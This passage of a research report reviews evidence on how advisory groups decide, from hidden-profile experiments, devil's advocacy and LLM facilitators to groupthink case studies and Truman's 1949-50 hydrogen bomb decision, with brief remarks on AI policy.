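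So a dissenter could be useful even when he was wrong, because he kept the others talking. Divided groups talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for unanimous groups. Some of the extra facts were about the candidate nobody had wanted. The members of one unanimous group compared preferences, found that they agreed and stopped without exchanging any facts.

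The evidence that a dissenter helps even when wrong is weak. Among groups in which every member initially preferred a wrong candidate, 12 of the 46 divided groups chose the best candidate, compared with 2 of the 28 unanimous groups. If one more unanimous group had chosen correctly, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test. The evidence that a dissenter helps when right is much stronger, since 26 of the 42 groups with such a dissenter chose correctly. But the experimenters couldn't randomly assign who would prefer the best candidate, and students who saw his merits despite a misleading information sheet may have been better judges or better arguers.

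An earlier study by some of the same researchers had less clear results. Groups with a lone dissenter chose the right candidate only 5 per cent of the time and unanimous groups never did, while groups with three different preferences did so half the time. Because there were only three candidates, one member of every fully divided group must already have preferred the right one.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why Stasser and Titus found no effect. First, giving people conflicting facts does not guarantee conflicting preferences, and at most 15 of the 57 groups in the 1985 study had the preferences its design called for. Second, two equal factions may influence each other differently from a majority and a lone dissenter. If the second explanation is right, a cabinet split into two camps might gain less than one with a few scattered doubters, but nobody can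 tell from these experiments.

### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A leader can't always find an adviser who disagrees, and can't easily replace all their advisers for each decision. Some organisations, including Israel's military intelligence, therefore use a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured option regardless of their own view. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view.

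Assigned opposition works fairly well compared with no opposition. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared ordinary consensus-seeking with devil's advocacy and with dialectical inquiry, in which one side argues for a plan and the other for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations than consensus-seeking, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted the decision more readily. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite Schwenk's meta-analysis (1990) as evidence that such techniques generally improve decisions.

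The evidence is mixed on which technique is better. Schweiger and his co-authors found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse in 25 groups working on a planning task, although the groups with a devil's advocate took longer to finish.

These studies have a weakness that matters for advisory circles. Greitemeyer and colleagues note that everyone in them typically received the same information, so the debate may have made each person think harder about facts they already had without helping anyone learn what a colleague knew. They therefore tested assigned advocacy on hidden profiles, with each member of a three-person group arguing for each option in turn, over four tasks. These groups brought up more facts than groups that talked freely, including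 more of the facts that only one member knew. They got better at this with practice, but practice did not significantly improve their decisions.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* reports a more encouraging experiment, in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit of a devil's advocate shrinks when the best option is harder to see.

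Assigned opposition looks worse when compared with real dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her collaborators. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that at least two others also wanted a low sum. In some conditions, another person argued for a high sum. Participants heard either that this was the person's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to argue for it, but the arguments were identical. Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case.

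The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. A follow-up study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. It compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: those known to agree with the side they had to argue, those known to disagree with it, and those whose opinion was unknown. The authentic dissenter did better than all three.

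One explanation is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending, as Nemeth said in an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. A real opponent might persuade the group or be persuaded by it. With a devil's advocate, the others can wait for the advocate to finish and feel that they have considered the objections.

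The arguments in the compensation experiment were the same, so the listeners must have been responding to what they believed about the speaker. A leader can therefore lose the benefit of authentic dissent too. If colleagues come to see an adviser as the person who always objects, they may discount the adviser's sincere objections much as they would a devil's advocate's.

Nemeth's experiments measured what individuals thought and produced, but better individual thinking doesn't always lead to a better group decision. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, studied a task closer to the work of an advisory circle. They put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations in groups of three and recorded which further information the groups asked to see. Unanimous groups tended to ask for material that supported their favoured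 option. A member who really preferred another option did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate. An advisory circle that commissions its own intelligence or safety tests could make the same mistake and collect a large amount of evidence for what it already believes.

### AI systems as facilitators

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can get groups to share more of what they know. The researchers recruited 1,475 American adults and had 281 groups choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, and others had a one-off reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or a language model that posted every 90 seconds. The model got the least active members to contribute more, so groups shared more facts. But neither the model nor the human facilitator significantly changed the decisions.

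Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result with 138 groups of three, each choosing an academic to hire. A language model monitored the group's chat and chose when to summarise, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It was not told which candidate was best. Groups chose the best candidate 56.5 per cent of the time with the model's help and 32.6 per cent without it. It made no difference whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

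The two studies used different models and instructions, but they also differed in whether the group members disagreed at the start. In the first, every member's facts favoured the same wrong city. In the second, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so the members began in disagreement. This fits the Munich results, in which groups that started divided did better. Perhaps a facilitator can help people settle a disagreement but can't easily create one.

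Some of the improvement in the second study may also come from how Córdova and colleagues counted success. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously for someone. More agreement could therefore raise the score without better judgement. The design also can't separate the effect of the devil's advocate messages from that of the summaries and prompts, because the same model delivered them all.

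### Biases that everyone shares

Pooling facts can't correct a mistake that every member of a group makes when weighing those facts. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on groups, which studied tendencies that psychologists link to aggressive foreign policy. One is to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. Another is to assume that harm was intended, as officials might if a rival country's AI system accidentally disrupted a port. The third is to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

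Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. It made little difference whether one person had the final say or the members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones and slightly more prone to disagreement. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea for improving decision-making". Joshua Kertzer applied the findings to Vladimir Putin, who might take more military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than expected. They suggest that consulting a group would not restrain him much.

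These results are compatible with the finding that dissent helps groups solve hidden-profile tasks. A colleague who has seen a different test result can correct a false belief, but three colleagues who all assume that a rival meant harm will probably reinforce one another. A leader would need an adviser who doubts that assumption, and choosing advisers for general variety may not provide one.

### From students to cabinets

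Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey used employees and managers, and Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a hidden profile to board members, but these groups still differ from a national security council. Officials would probably pool facts better than students do. A Treasury official knows roughly what information the intelligence agencies have that he lacks, and knowing who had which information was one of the few things that helped groups in the laboratory. But officials may also be more stubborn, because someone who has defended a policy for ten years will give it up less easily than a student will give up a preference for a fictional pilot.

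Using strangers probably also exaggerates how poorly groups share information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three identify the suspect in a crial case. Groups of strangers did best when every member had all the evidence, but when each member held unique clues, groups of three acquaintances, or of two acquaintances and a stranger, did better because people who knew each other pooled their clues. A leader's long-serving advisers may therefore share facts better than these experiments suggest. But strangers have no friendship to protect, so the experiments may miss the pressure to agree that Janis described in close groups.

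The experimenters knew the right answer, which probably makes dissent look more useful than it is. In Munich they told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best, so members had good reason to keep looking. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, gave students a murder mystery and told some groups that the evidence was sufficient to solve it and others that it was not. Groups that believed they could solve it were less likely to neglect unshared facts. A meta-analysis of 72 studies, which Jarrett (2009) describes in *How to improve group decision making*, likewise found that groups did better on problems with a correct answer than on matters of opinion. An argument about whether a future model will escape human control is much closer to a matter of opinion. The dissenter has no missing fact that settles it, so the discussion may not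 change anyone's mind.

Hidden profiles are also designed so that first impressions are wrong, which further exaggerates the benefit of dissent. Suppose that first impressions are wrong in only one government decision in five, and that any group finds the best option in the other four. With the Munich success rates, unanimous groups would be right 81 per cent of the time and groups with a mistaken dissenter 85 per cent. The gain falls from 19 percentage points to 4, before counting the delay on decisions where the first impression was right. Four points could still matter a lot when the decision is whether to release a dangerous model, but would matter much less on routine business.

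The absence of serious stakes in these experiments also matters, because members faced no penalty for disagreeing. Low effort is not the concern, since Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid groups for good choices and most still chose the inferior option. In Munich, all three members entered the same raffle if the group was right, and nobody's next job depended on pleasing the other two. An official whose leader rewards agreement, as in Prendergast's model, may never mention an objection, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that dissent is worthless if nobody expresses it. Advisers who privately disagree but are afraid to say so may therefore do no better than the unanimous groups, which found the best candidate 7 per cent of the time.

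## Studies that compare many government decisions

Janis developed the idea of groupthink by studying governments rather than laboratory groups. In an early draft of his argument, he describes spending two years on a question John F. Kennedy asked after the Bay of Pigs invasion failed in April 1961: "How could we have been so stupid?" Stupidity could not explain the failure, because Kennedy's advisers included exceptionally intelligent people. Eighteen months later, many of the same people advised him through the Cuban missile crisis, which ended without a war, so Janis looked for the difference between the two cases in how the group worked together.

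### One president, two decisions on Cuba

In 1961 the Central Intelligence Agency wanted to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. By Janis's account, the officials who had devised the plan also presented it to the president and answered questions about it. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, objected in writing but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told him to stop objecting because the president had made up his mind. Castro's forces defeated the landing within three days.

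When American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, Kennedy changed how he worked with his advisers. He stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, and he brought in outside specialists. He wanted advisers to question every part of the problem instead of defending their departments, and Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen took on the job of attacking weak arguments. Separate groups wrote the cases for an air strike and for a naval blockade, then criticised each other's papers. Kennedy chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

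Other things had changed besides the process. Kennedy had inherited the Bay of Pigs invasion plan from Dwight Eisenhower's administration, whereas nobody had a finished plan for responding to the missiles in Cuba. The risk of nuclear war gave everyone a reason to be careful. Kennedy had also learned from the failed invasion to distrust confident experts, which might have improved his judgement however his meetings were run.

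Declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that appeared over the next 25 years suggest that group pressure mattered less than Janis thought. They suggest that Kennedy at the Bay of Pigs, and Lyndon Johnson in Vietnam, judged their options mainly by how much each might hurt them politically and damage their reputations. If so, a more outspoken Schlesinger might have changed nothing, because he would have been addressing the military question when Kennedy's main concern was political. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (Raven, 1998) offers another explanation, a "runaway norm" that pushed the group further and further in the direction it already favoured.

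Kennedy's secret recordings of many of the meetings also change the account of the missile crisis. On 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. The tapes show Kennedy repeatedly arguing that this was a reasonable trade, while most of his advisers opposed it for fear of splitting NATO. That evening he met a smaller group, and Robert Kennedy then privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would go, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. Several members of the committee that Janis admired did not know about the promise, and the public learned the details only decades later.

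In the best-known example of open deliberation, Kennedy hid a crucial step from much of the circle, and that secrecy helped to end the crisis. He was also the main dissenter that day, while his advisers pressed for the riskier course. The wider discussion still helped to produce the blockade and probably helped to prevent an early attack, because in the first days many of those present, including Kennedy, had leaned towards an air strike.

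### Attempts to score groupthink

Janis based his theory of groupthink on four failures (Pearl Harbor, the invasion of North Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) and two successes (the Cuban missile crisis and the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe). He later added the Watergate cover-up. The same cases could not also be used to test the theory. In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) complained that articles for managers, lawyers and doctors kept warning against groupthink even though the research behind it was problematic.

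*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews the results of other researchers who re-examined the cases. One of them, Clark McCauley, checked each decision for eight conditions that were supposed to produce groupthink. He treated the missile crisis as two decisions, because the group agreed very quickly on a tough military response and only then considered carefully what form it should take. He classed the first as groupthink and the second as sound.

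| Decision | Conditions present, out of eight | Groupthink? |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | 3 | Yes |
| Marshall Plan | 4 | No |
| Bay of Pigs | 5 | Yes |
| North Korea | 5 | Yes |
| Missile crisis: form of the response | 5 | No |
| Missile crisis: use of a military response | 6 | Yes |
| Vietnam | 6 | Yes |
| Watergate | 8 | Yes |

The number of conditions present predicts little here, since Pearl Harbor had fewer than either success. McCauley thought that three conditions mattered most: isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite option, and members with similar backgrounds and views.

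He also found that people agreed for different reasons. In the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, members went along in public but kept private doubts. In the other four cases of groupthink, they believed in the decision. Protecting people who speak up could help when members have private doubts, but not when nobody has an objection to voice.

The members of a group also do not have to like one another. Raven's earlier study of Watergate described Richard Nixon's aides as bound together by loyalty to him and a wish to belong, rather than by affection for one another. Janis replied that Raven had counted twelve people, but that only five made the real decisions and those five did get on. Paul 't Hart came closer to Raven's view in studying the Iran–Contra affair, in which Ronald Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran and gave some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. He argued that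 strong ties to a leader can make subordinates act on what they expect the leader to want, without being told. Raven's and 't Hart's studies provide some of the most direct evidence in the groupthink literature that loyalty can do harm, but they cover only two scandals.

In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reanalysed ten decisions, including seven that Janis had studied. For each one, they used books and articles about the case to sort a set of statements about the group from most to least characteristic. They then compared the resulting profile with ideal profiles of groupthink and of careful decision-making. The results matched Janis's classifications of his seven cases. The British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also fitted groupthink, but Jimmy Carter's disastrous 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran did not. A statistical model of the ten cases linked faulty organisation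 and procedures to groupthink, but gave little support to Janis's idea that close-knit groups are especially prone to it.

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, studied whether better decision-making processes go with better results. They checked American presidents' handling of 19 crises since the Second World War for seven decision-making faults, such as ignoring alternatives, searching poorly for information and making no contingency plans. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. Crises with more faults tended to turn out worse on both measures.

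*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) is a similar study of 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, using 21 expert raters. Schafer and Crichlow expanded it into a book in 2010. Both the group's structure and its handling of information were related to outcomes. Stress and shortage of time mattered very little for outcomes or for how well groups handled information. This is mildly encouraging for AI emergencies, although a model already helping attackers might leave a government less time than most of these crises did.

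Hindsight may have biased all of these studies. The people scoring the process relied on histories written by people who knew how things had ended. Suppose that every group makes three of the seven mistakes, whatever the outcome, and that historians notice 90 per cent of the mistakes behind a failure but only 40 per cent of those behind a success. Scorers would then find an average of 2.7 mistakes in failures and 1.2 in successes. Process and outcome would seem closely linked even though they were unrelated. Having different people score the process and rate the outcome doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from the histories.

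Incomplete histories cause a related problem. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) re-examined the missile crisis, the best-documented case in the 1987 study, and argued that new evidence undermined both the study's conclusions and its criteria. Herek and colleagues responded in the same issue of the journal. Because the study covered only 19 crises, changing a few scores could affect its results considerably.

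An earlier study by Tetlock avoids part of the hindsight problem by using leaders' public statements instead of later histories. Leaders in Janis's groupthink cases talked about the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more, as the theory predicts. It also predicts that they would be more negative about their opponents, but they were not. However, a president may simplify in public what he has discussed carefully in private.

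### Whether hawkish advisers get hawkish policies

Jost and colleagues studied American foreign policy meetings to see whether the views of the advisers in the room affect what the president decides, without judging how the decisions turned out. The choice of advisers can matter through the advice they give only if their views have such an effect.

The researchers first needed to measure how hawkish each of 1,134 officials was, without inferring it from the decisions they wanted to explain. Cold War surveys of American foreign policy leaders included fifteen questions on topics such as using force to contain communism. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the answers from a person's sex, decade of birth, education, party, and military and diplomatic experience. They then used the model and the officials' biographies to give each official a score from 0 to 1, correcting for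 the two parties having swapped positions on foreign policy. Admiral Arthur Radford, for example, scored 0.72, and Richard Nixon, as Eisenhower's vice president, scored 0.42.

These scores describe people with similar careers rather than individual advisers, so a general who had come to hate war would still be scored as a hawk. Random errors of this kind would usually make the advisers' influence look weaker than it was.

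The researchers then divided the records into 104,504 separate contributions, each an uninterrupted stretch of speech by one person. Hawks spoke more about threats and violence. The most hawkish speakers used about 73 per cent fewer words about diplomacy, relative to the average, than the least hawkish. In a sample the researchers coded by hand, officials at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict.

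Finally, they classified 702 of the decisions towards adversaries as conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 as cooperative. They used statistical models to predict how many conflictual decisions a meeting would produce, giving more weight to advisers who spoke more often.

| Whose hawkishness changes | Conflictual decisions per meeting at the lowest level | At the highest level |
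|---|---|---|
| Everyone who spoke, on average | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Advisers, weighted by how often they spoke | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| The president alone | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The threefold increase for advisers compares the most dovish meeting with the most hawkish, a far bigger change than a president would normally make. If Radford and Nixon were the only advisers in a meeting, and Radford's share of their contributions rose from half to three quarters, the expected number of conflictual decisions would still rise substantially, by about 26 per cent (with an uncertainty range of 9 to 45 per cent).

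The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference. But one unusual president among the eight could distort this result, so it isn't enough to conclude that presidents don't matter. Eisenhower's administration alone accounts for 417 of the 950 decisions.

Jost and colleagues checked in several ways whether the advisers were simply reflecting the president. They compared meetings under the same president, and they found that advisers' hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, which would be odd if hawkish presidents hired only hawks. In a test that did not rely on the meetings, they compared the average hawkishness of senior officials in each month with the number of military confrontations that began. More hawkish teams were again associated with more conflict. The president could not have influenced this result by choosing whom to invite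 to a particular meeting, but he had still chosen the team and might have picked hawks because he expected conflict.

These results do not show whether the decisions were good. The blockade of Cuba and the Bay of Pigs invasion both count as conflictual, although the blockade is the standard example of a success and the invasion is the standard example of a failure. More hawkish advice might have been wise in some months and reckless in others.

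The study also measures the advisers' average view, not the range of their views. If all speak equally often, two hawks at 0.7 and two doves at 0.3 give the same average as four people at 0.5, but only the first group is likely to have a serious argument. The results show that it matters who the advisers are, but not that a divided group makes better decisions than a united one. They provide even less evidence about loyalty. Jost and colleagues warn that their account may not apply where leaders can punish disagreement arbitrarily, especially in the personalist regimes that Jessica Weeks has studied.

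### When the government knows but the leader does not

An adviser can influence a decision only with information that reaches the meeting. Jost (2023), in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, distinguishes three ways of connecting a leader to the diplomatic, military and intelligence services. In an integrated system, the services all have access to the leader and can challenge one another's claims. In a siloed system, they report to the leader but share little with one another, so nobody catches their mistakes. In a fragmented system, they have trouble getting information to the leader.

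In *Bureaucracies at War*, Jost argues that leaders miscalculate less under integrated systems. He compares institutions around the world from 1946 to 2015 and finds that how well leaders perform in crises depends on how these institutions are designed. He also examines individual decisions. He writes that as India pushed military posts into territory disputed with China before their 1962 war, the prime minister's defence advisers feared that Chinese deployments would make the posts impossible to hold. In war games the United States ran before it began bombing North Vietnam, escalation repeatedly failed to stop Hanoi from supporting the insurgency in the South.

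The Vietnam example shows how hard it is to tell whether a leader lacked information or was unwilling to act on it. If Johnson mainly feared that losing would hurt him politically, a better briefing on the war games might not have changed his decision.

Jost argues that some leaders accept less accurate information in exchange for political safety, because services that share what they know can also act together against the leader. This is a version of the trade-off between loyalty and competence that applies to whole departments. The White House's suspension of meetings between departments in 2025, which Curlee described, would count as a move away from an integrated system, whatever the motive.

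The same fear makes the statistics harder to interpret. A leader who expects a coup may both keep the services apart and start a risky war to win support at home. The poor institutions and the bad war would then occur together without one causing the other.

Closed institutions can also garble what a leader tells other countries. In *Lost in Transmission*, Casler and Jost (2025) compared India's negotiations with China in 1962, before India reformed its national security institutions, with its negotiations with Pakistan in 1965, after the reforms. They found that officials with poor links to the leader were more likely to send foreign governments messages that differed from what the leader meant. China and Pakistan were very different opponents, so the reforms may not explain the whole difference. The same problem could easily arise with AI. For example, a president might want to tell a rival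 that an AI system had disrupted the rival's port by accident, but the defence and foreign ministries might each send a different version of the message.

Even when information reaches leaders reliably, they still have to judge it. Saunders compares the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, in which several of the same officials served both George H. W. Bush and his son. The father had been vice president and director of central intelligence, while the son had been a state governor. Saunders argues that an experienced president is better at monitoring advisers and drawing on varied advice. Experience also affects how credibly a president can delegate to experienced advisers, and therefore how thoroughly the government gathers information. An inexperienced president may be drawn to policies that only appear certain. Saunders argues that the son's inexperience made his advisers' biases worse,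 and that their own long experience could not make up for it.

The two wars also differed in other ways, most importantly that the second followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jost and colleagues tested part of Saunders's argument using their data on Cold War meetings, and found that hawkish advisers had about as much influence on experienced presidents as on inexperienced ones. But the data show only which way policy moved, and the argument is about how well a president supervises advisers and manages risk, so this finding doesn't settle the matter.

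### Political appointees and programme performance

Researchers have more directly measured the performance of people who run government programmes. George W. Bush's budget office scored federal programmes from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results, with half the weight on results. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) used the scores of 614 programmes to compare politically appointed bureau chiefs with those who had risen through the civil service.

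Programmes under political appointees scored five to six points lower than those under career officials, after adjusting for the type and size of the programme and the politics of its creation. That is roughly the gap between the 5th percentile and the 10th. Appointees had more education and more experience of managing businesses, but neither was related to performance. Earlier experience in the bureau and a longer time in the job were related to better performance. About 71 per cent of career chiefs had worked in their bureau before, compared with 25 per cent of Senate-confirmed chiefs, and career chiefs had been in post for an average of 38 months, compared with 20.

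Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, examined loyalty more directly by identifying appointees who had worked for the president's campaign or party. Using data on 1,016 programmes, they estimated that programmes run by these appointees scored 9 to 13 points lower than those run by other appointees. However, the result rests on only 16 managers. When Gallo and Lewis compared programmes within the same department, the gap fell to 4 to 6 points, and they could no longer rule out chance with much confidence.

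Only 44 per cent of the career executives Gallo and Lewis cite thought the scores reflected real differences between programmes even some of the time. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only agencies whose executives trusted the scores more, and programmes run by campaign and party appointees still scored lower. Any bias in the grading would probably have favoured the president's own appointees, in which case the true gap is larger.

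The result about protection from dismissal held up less well. In Lewis's first study, programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher. In the larger dataset the advantage was about five points, and it disappeared among the more trusted scores.

Running a programme is different from advising a president, and campaign work is only a rough sign of loyalty. A campaign veteran might manage disaster relief poorly but be an excellent judge of what Congress will accept. The more useful finding about a leader's advisers may be that knowledge of a particular agency mattered more than general ability.

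Lewis also describes a study of economic forecasts by American states, which can be checked against the eventual figures. The most accurate agencies combined the two kinds of official, with either a political appointee leading career staff or a career director leading staff whom politicians could dismiss. Federal forecasts for the current year showed no such pattern. Still, the state results are among the few from real governments that link a mixed group to accuracy.

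### From wars and programmes to technology

These studies provide strong evidence that advisers' views affect policy, and weaker evidence that a careful decision process leads to better outcomes. The evidence that political loyalty lowers performance is suggestive but comes mainly from studies of managers. No study has yet measured advisers' range of views, their loyalty and the quality of the decision in the same large set of cases.

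For the most part, this research covers technology decisions only incidentally. Jost and colleagues count a decision to speed up weapons tests as a substantive foreign policy choice, but their data do not record whether the weapon worked or whether anyone explained the technical doubts to the president. Their hawkishness score would also be hard to apply to AI, because fear of China can lead an adviser to support either strict controls or fast releases. Researchers would need separate measures of how dangerous an adviser thinks AI is, how urgent he thinks the race with rivals is, and how much he trusts companies to test their own models.

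Judging performance would be harder too. Bush's budget office gave research and development programmes some of its highest scores, and Lewis suggests that politicians interfere less with these programmes because they find them hard to understand. The graders could also have been too generous because they had the same trouble understanding the programmes. An office that tests AI models might receive high marks for years before anyone discovered that its tests missed the most dangerous abilities.

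Researchers could at least avoid hindsight in future studies by giving coders only documents written before the outcome was known. The coders could then record whether the president saw the main technical objection, who made it and how it was answered. Most such documents on AI are still not public, but many from the debates over the hydrogen bomb and missile defence now are.

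## Archives on American science advisers, from the hydrogen bomb to missile defence

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, a few American officials and physicists wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. It would use the explosion of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to fuse light ones, and could release up to 1,000 times as much energy. President Harry Truman ordered the work to proceed on 31 January 1950, after a debate that stayed almost entirely secret until its last weeks. Most of the papers are now public, so historians can trace who advised him, what they wrote and how much of it he read.

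### Three months of advice

The first recorded proposal came from Lewis Strauss, one of five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that developed nuclear weapons. On 5 October he urged his colleagues to commit as much talent and money as had gone into the first atomic bombs. The Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists whose technical advice it nearly always followed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, chaired the committee.

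Eight of the General Advisory Committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949. They estimated that a determined effort had a "better than even chance" of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked (General Advisory Committee, 1949). No member would endorse giving the bomb high priority. In the same report they asked for more atomic weapons for battlefield use, so they did not object to nuclear weapons in general.

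The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the country to renounce the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. They feared the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide", thought that the existing atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, and hoped that American restraint would set an example. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi condemned the bomb even more strongly, as "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed inviting other countries to join in a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States could probably detect another country's test from a distance.

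The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back. The report mentions his absence but not his opinion, so the committee looked more united than it was.

The Commission normally decided for itself which weapons to develop, but on 9 November its chairman, David Lilienthal, left this decision to Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). Lilienthal was one of three commissioners who opposed the bomb. He argued that it would add little to American strength and would persuade much of the world that the United States was resigned to war. Another opponent, the physicist Henry Smyth, thought that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a full-speed programme. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls and to build the bomb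 if that failed. Dean feared that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a monopoly.

The bomb's opponents had a majority on the Commission, so Strauss and Dean were the dissenters there. Strauss had earlier been right to urge the Pentagon to set up the monitoring system that later detected the Soviet test, as *Strauss Champions U.S. Hydrogen Bomb Development* recounts. After losing the vote, he made his own appeal to the president. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, dated 25 November, Strauss (1949) argued that the Soviet Union might already be well along in developing the bomb and that "a government of atheists" would not give it up on moral grounds. He added that some of the scientists now opposing the bomb had recommended research on it in June 1945.

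*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that most of the leading scientists changed their positions on the hydrogen bomb, some more than once. Fermi supported work on it during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and opposed it in October 1949.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb lobbied much harder than its opponents. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote Truman a letter that he said was easily the longest he had ever sent him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in *The United States Military Position* (1949) that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable". Oppenheimer's committee had accepted an order to keep its advice secret, and Rabi later regretted that the committee had left the lobbying to the other side.

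McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what happened next in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defence Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. Their first meeting was so stormy that Acheson negotiated with the other two separately. He also talked to Oppenheimer and Conant, but could not see why Stalin would copy American restraint.

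Acheson's own staff gave him little reason to reconsider. Gordon Arneson, his aide on atomic energy, told Johnson (1989) in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* that the four State Department officials handling the question never had to persuade one another, because they all thought there was no choice. George Kennan, the department's best-known opponent of the hydrogen bomb, was not one of the four. His long paper reached Acheson after Truman had decided, and Kennan had written it without knowing how many atomic bombs the United States had.

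By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that the chiefs' position made good sense. On 31 January the three advisers brought him their recommendation to proceed, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. Truman cut Lilienthal short as he expressed his regret, and did not read the supporting analysis. According to Arneson, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" and, when everyone nodded, replied that there was no choice.

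In a letter the same day, Truman (1950) told Lilienthal to find out whether the bomb was feasible and to release nothing more about it without his approval. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that the Commission would "continue its work". In a passage of their recommendation that appears in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, his advisers had raised the danger that starting with a feasibility study might prejudge the larger decision. In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

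### The option nobody developed

Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, racing ahead or unilaterally renouncing the bomb, but complained that there was a third. Nobody could trust a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and other countries could detect a large test from abroad. The United States could therefore have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests, without inspectors on Soviet soil, while its scientists continued theoretical work. Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing this, but nobody asked them to elaborate.

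Bundy slightly overstates the case when he says that nobody presented such a choice to Truman. In its memorandum of 9 November, the Commission told the president that two scientists favoured renouncing the bomb only if the Soviet Union did the same, that the United States could probably detect a first Soviet test, and that Dean and Strauss wanted a secret approach to Moscow. Truman therefore had most of the relevant information in one document almost three months before he decided, but no adviser turned it into a proposal he could accept or refuse. The situation somewhat resembled the hidden profiles that psychologists set, except that everyone could see the facts.

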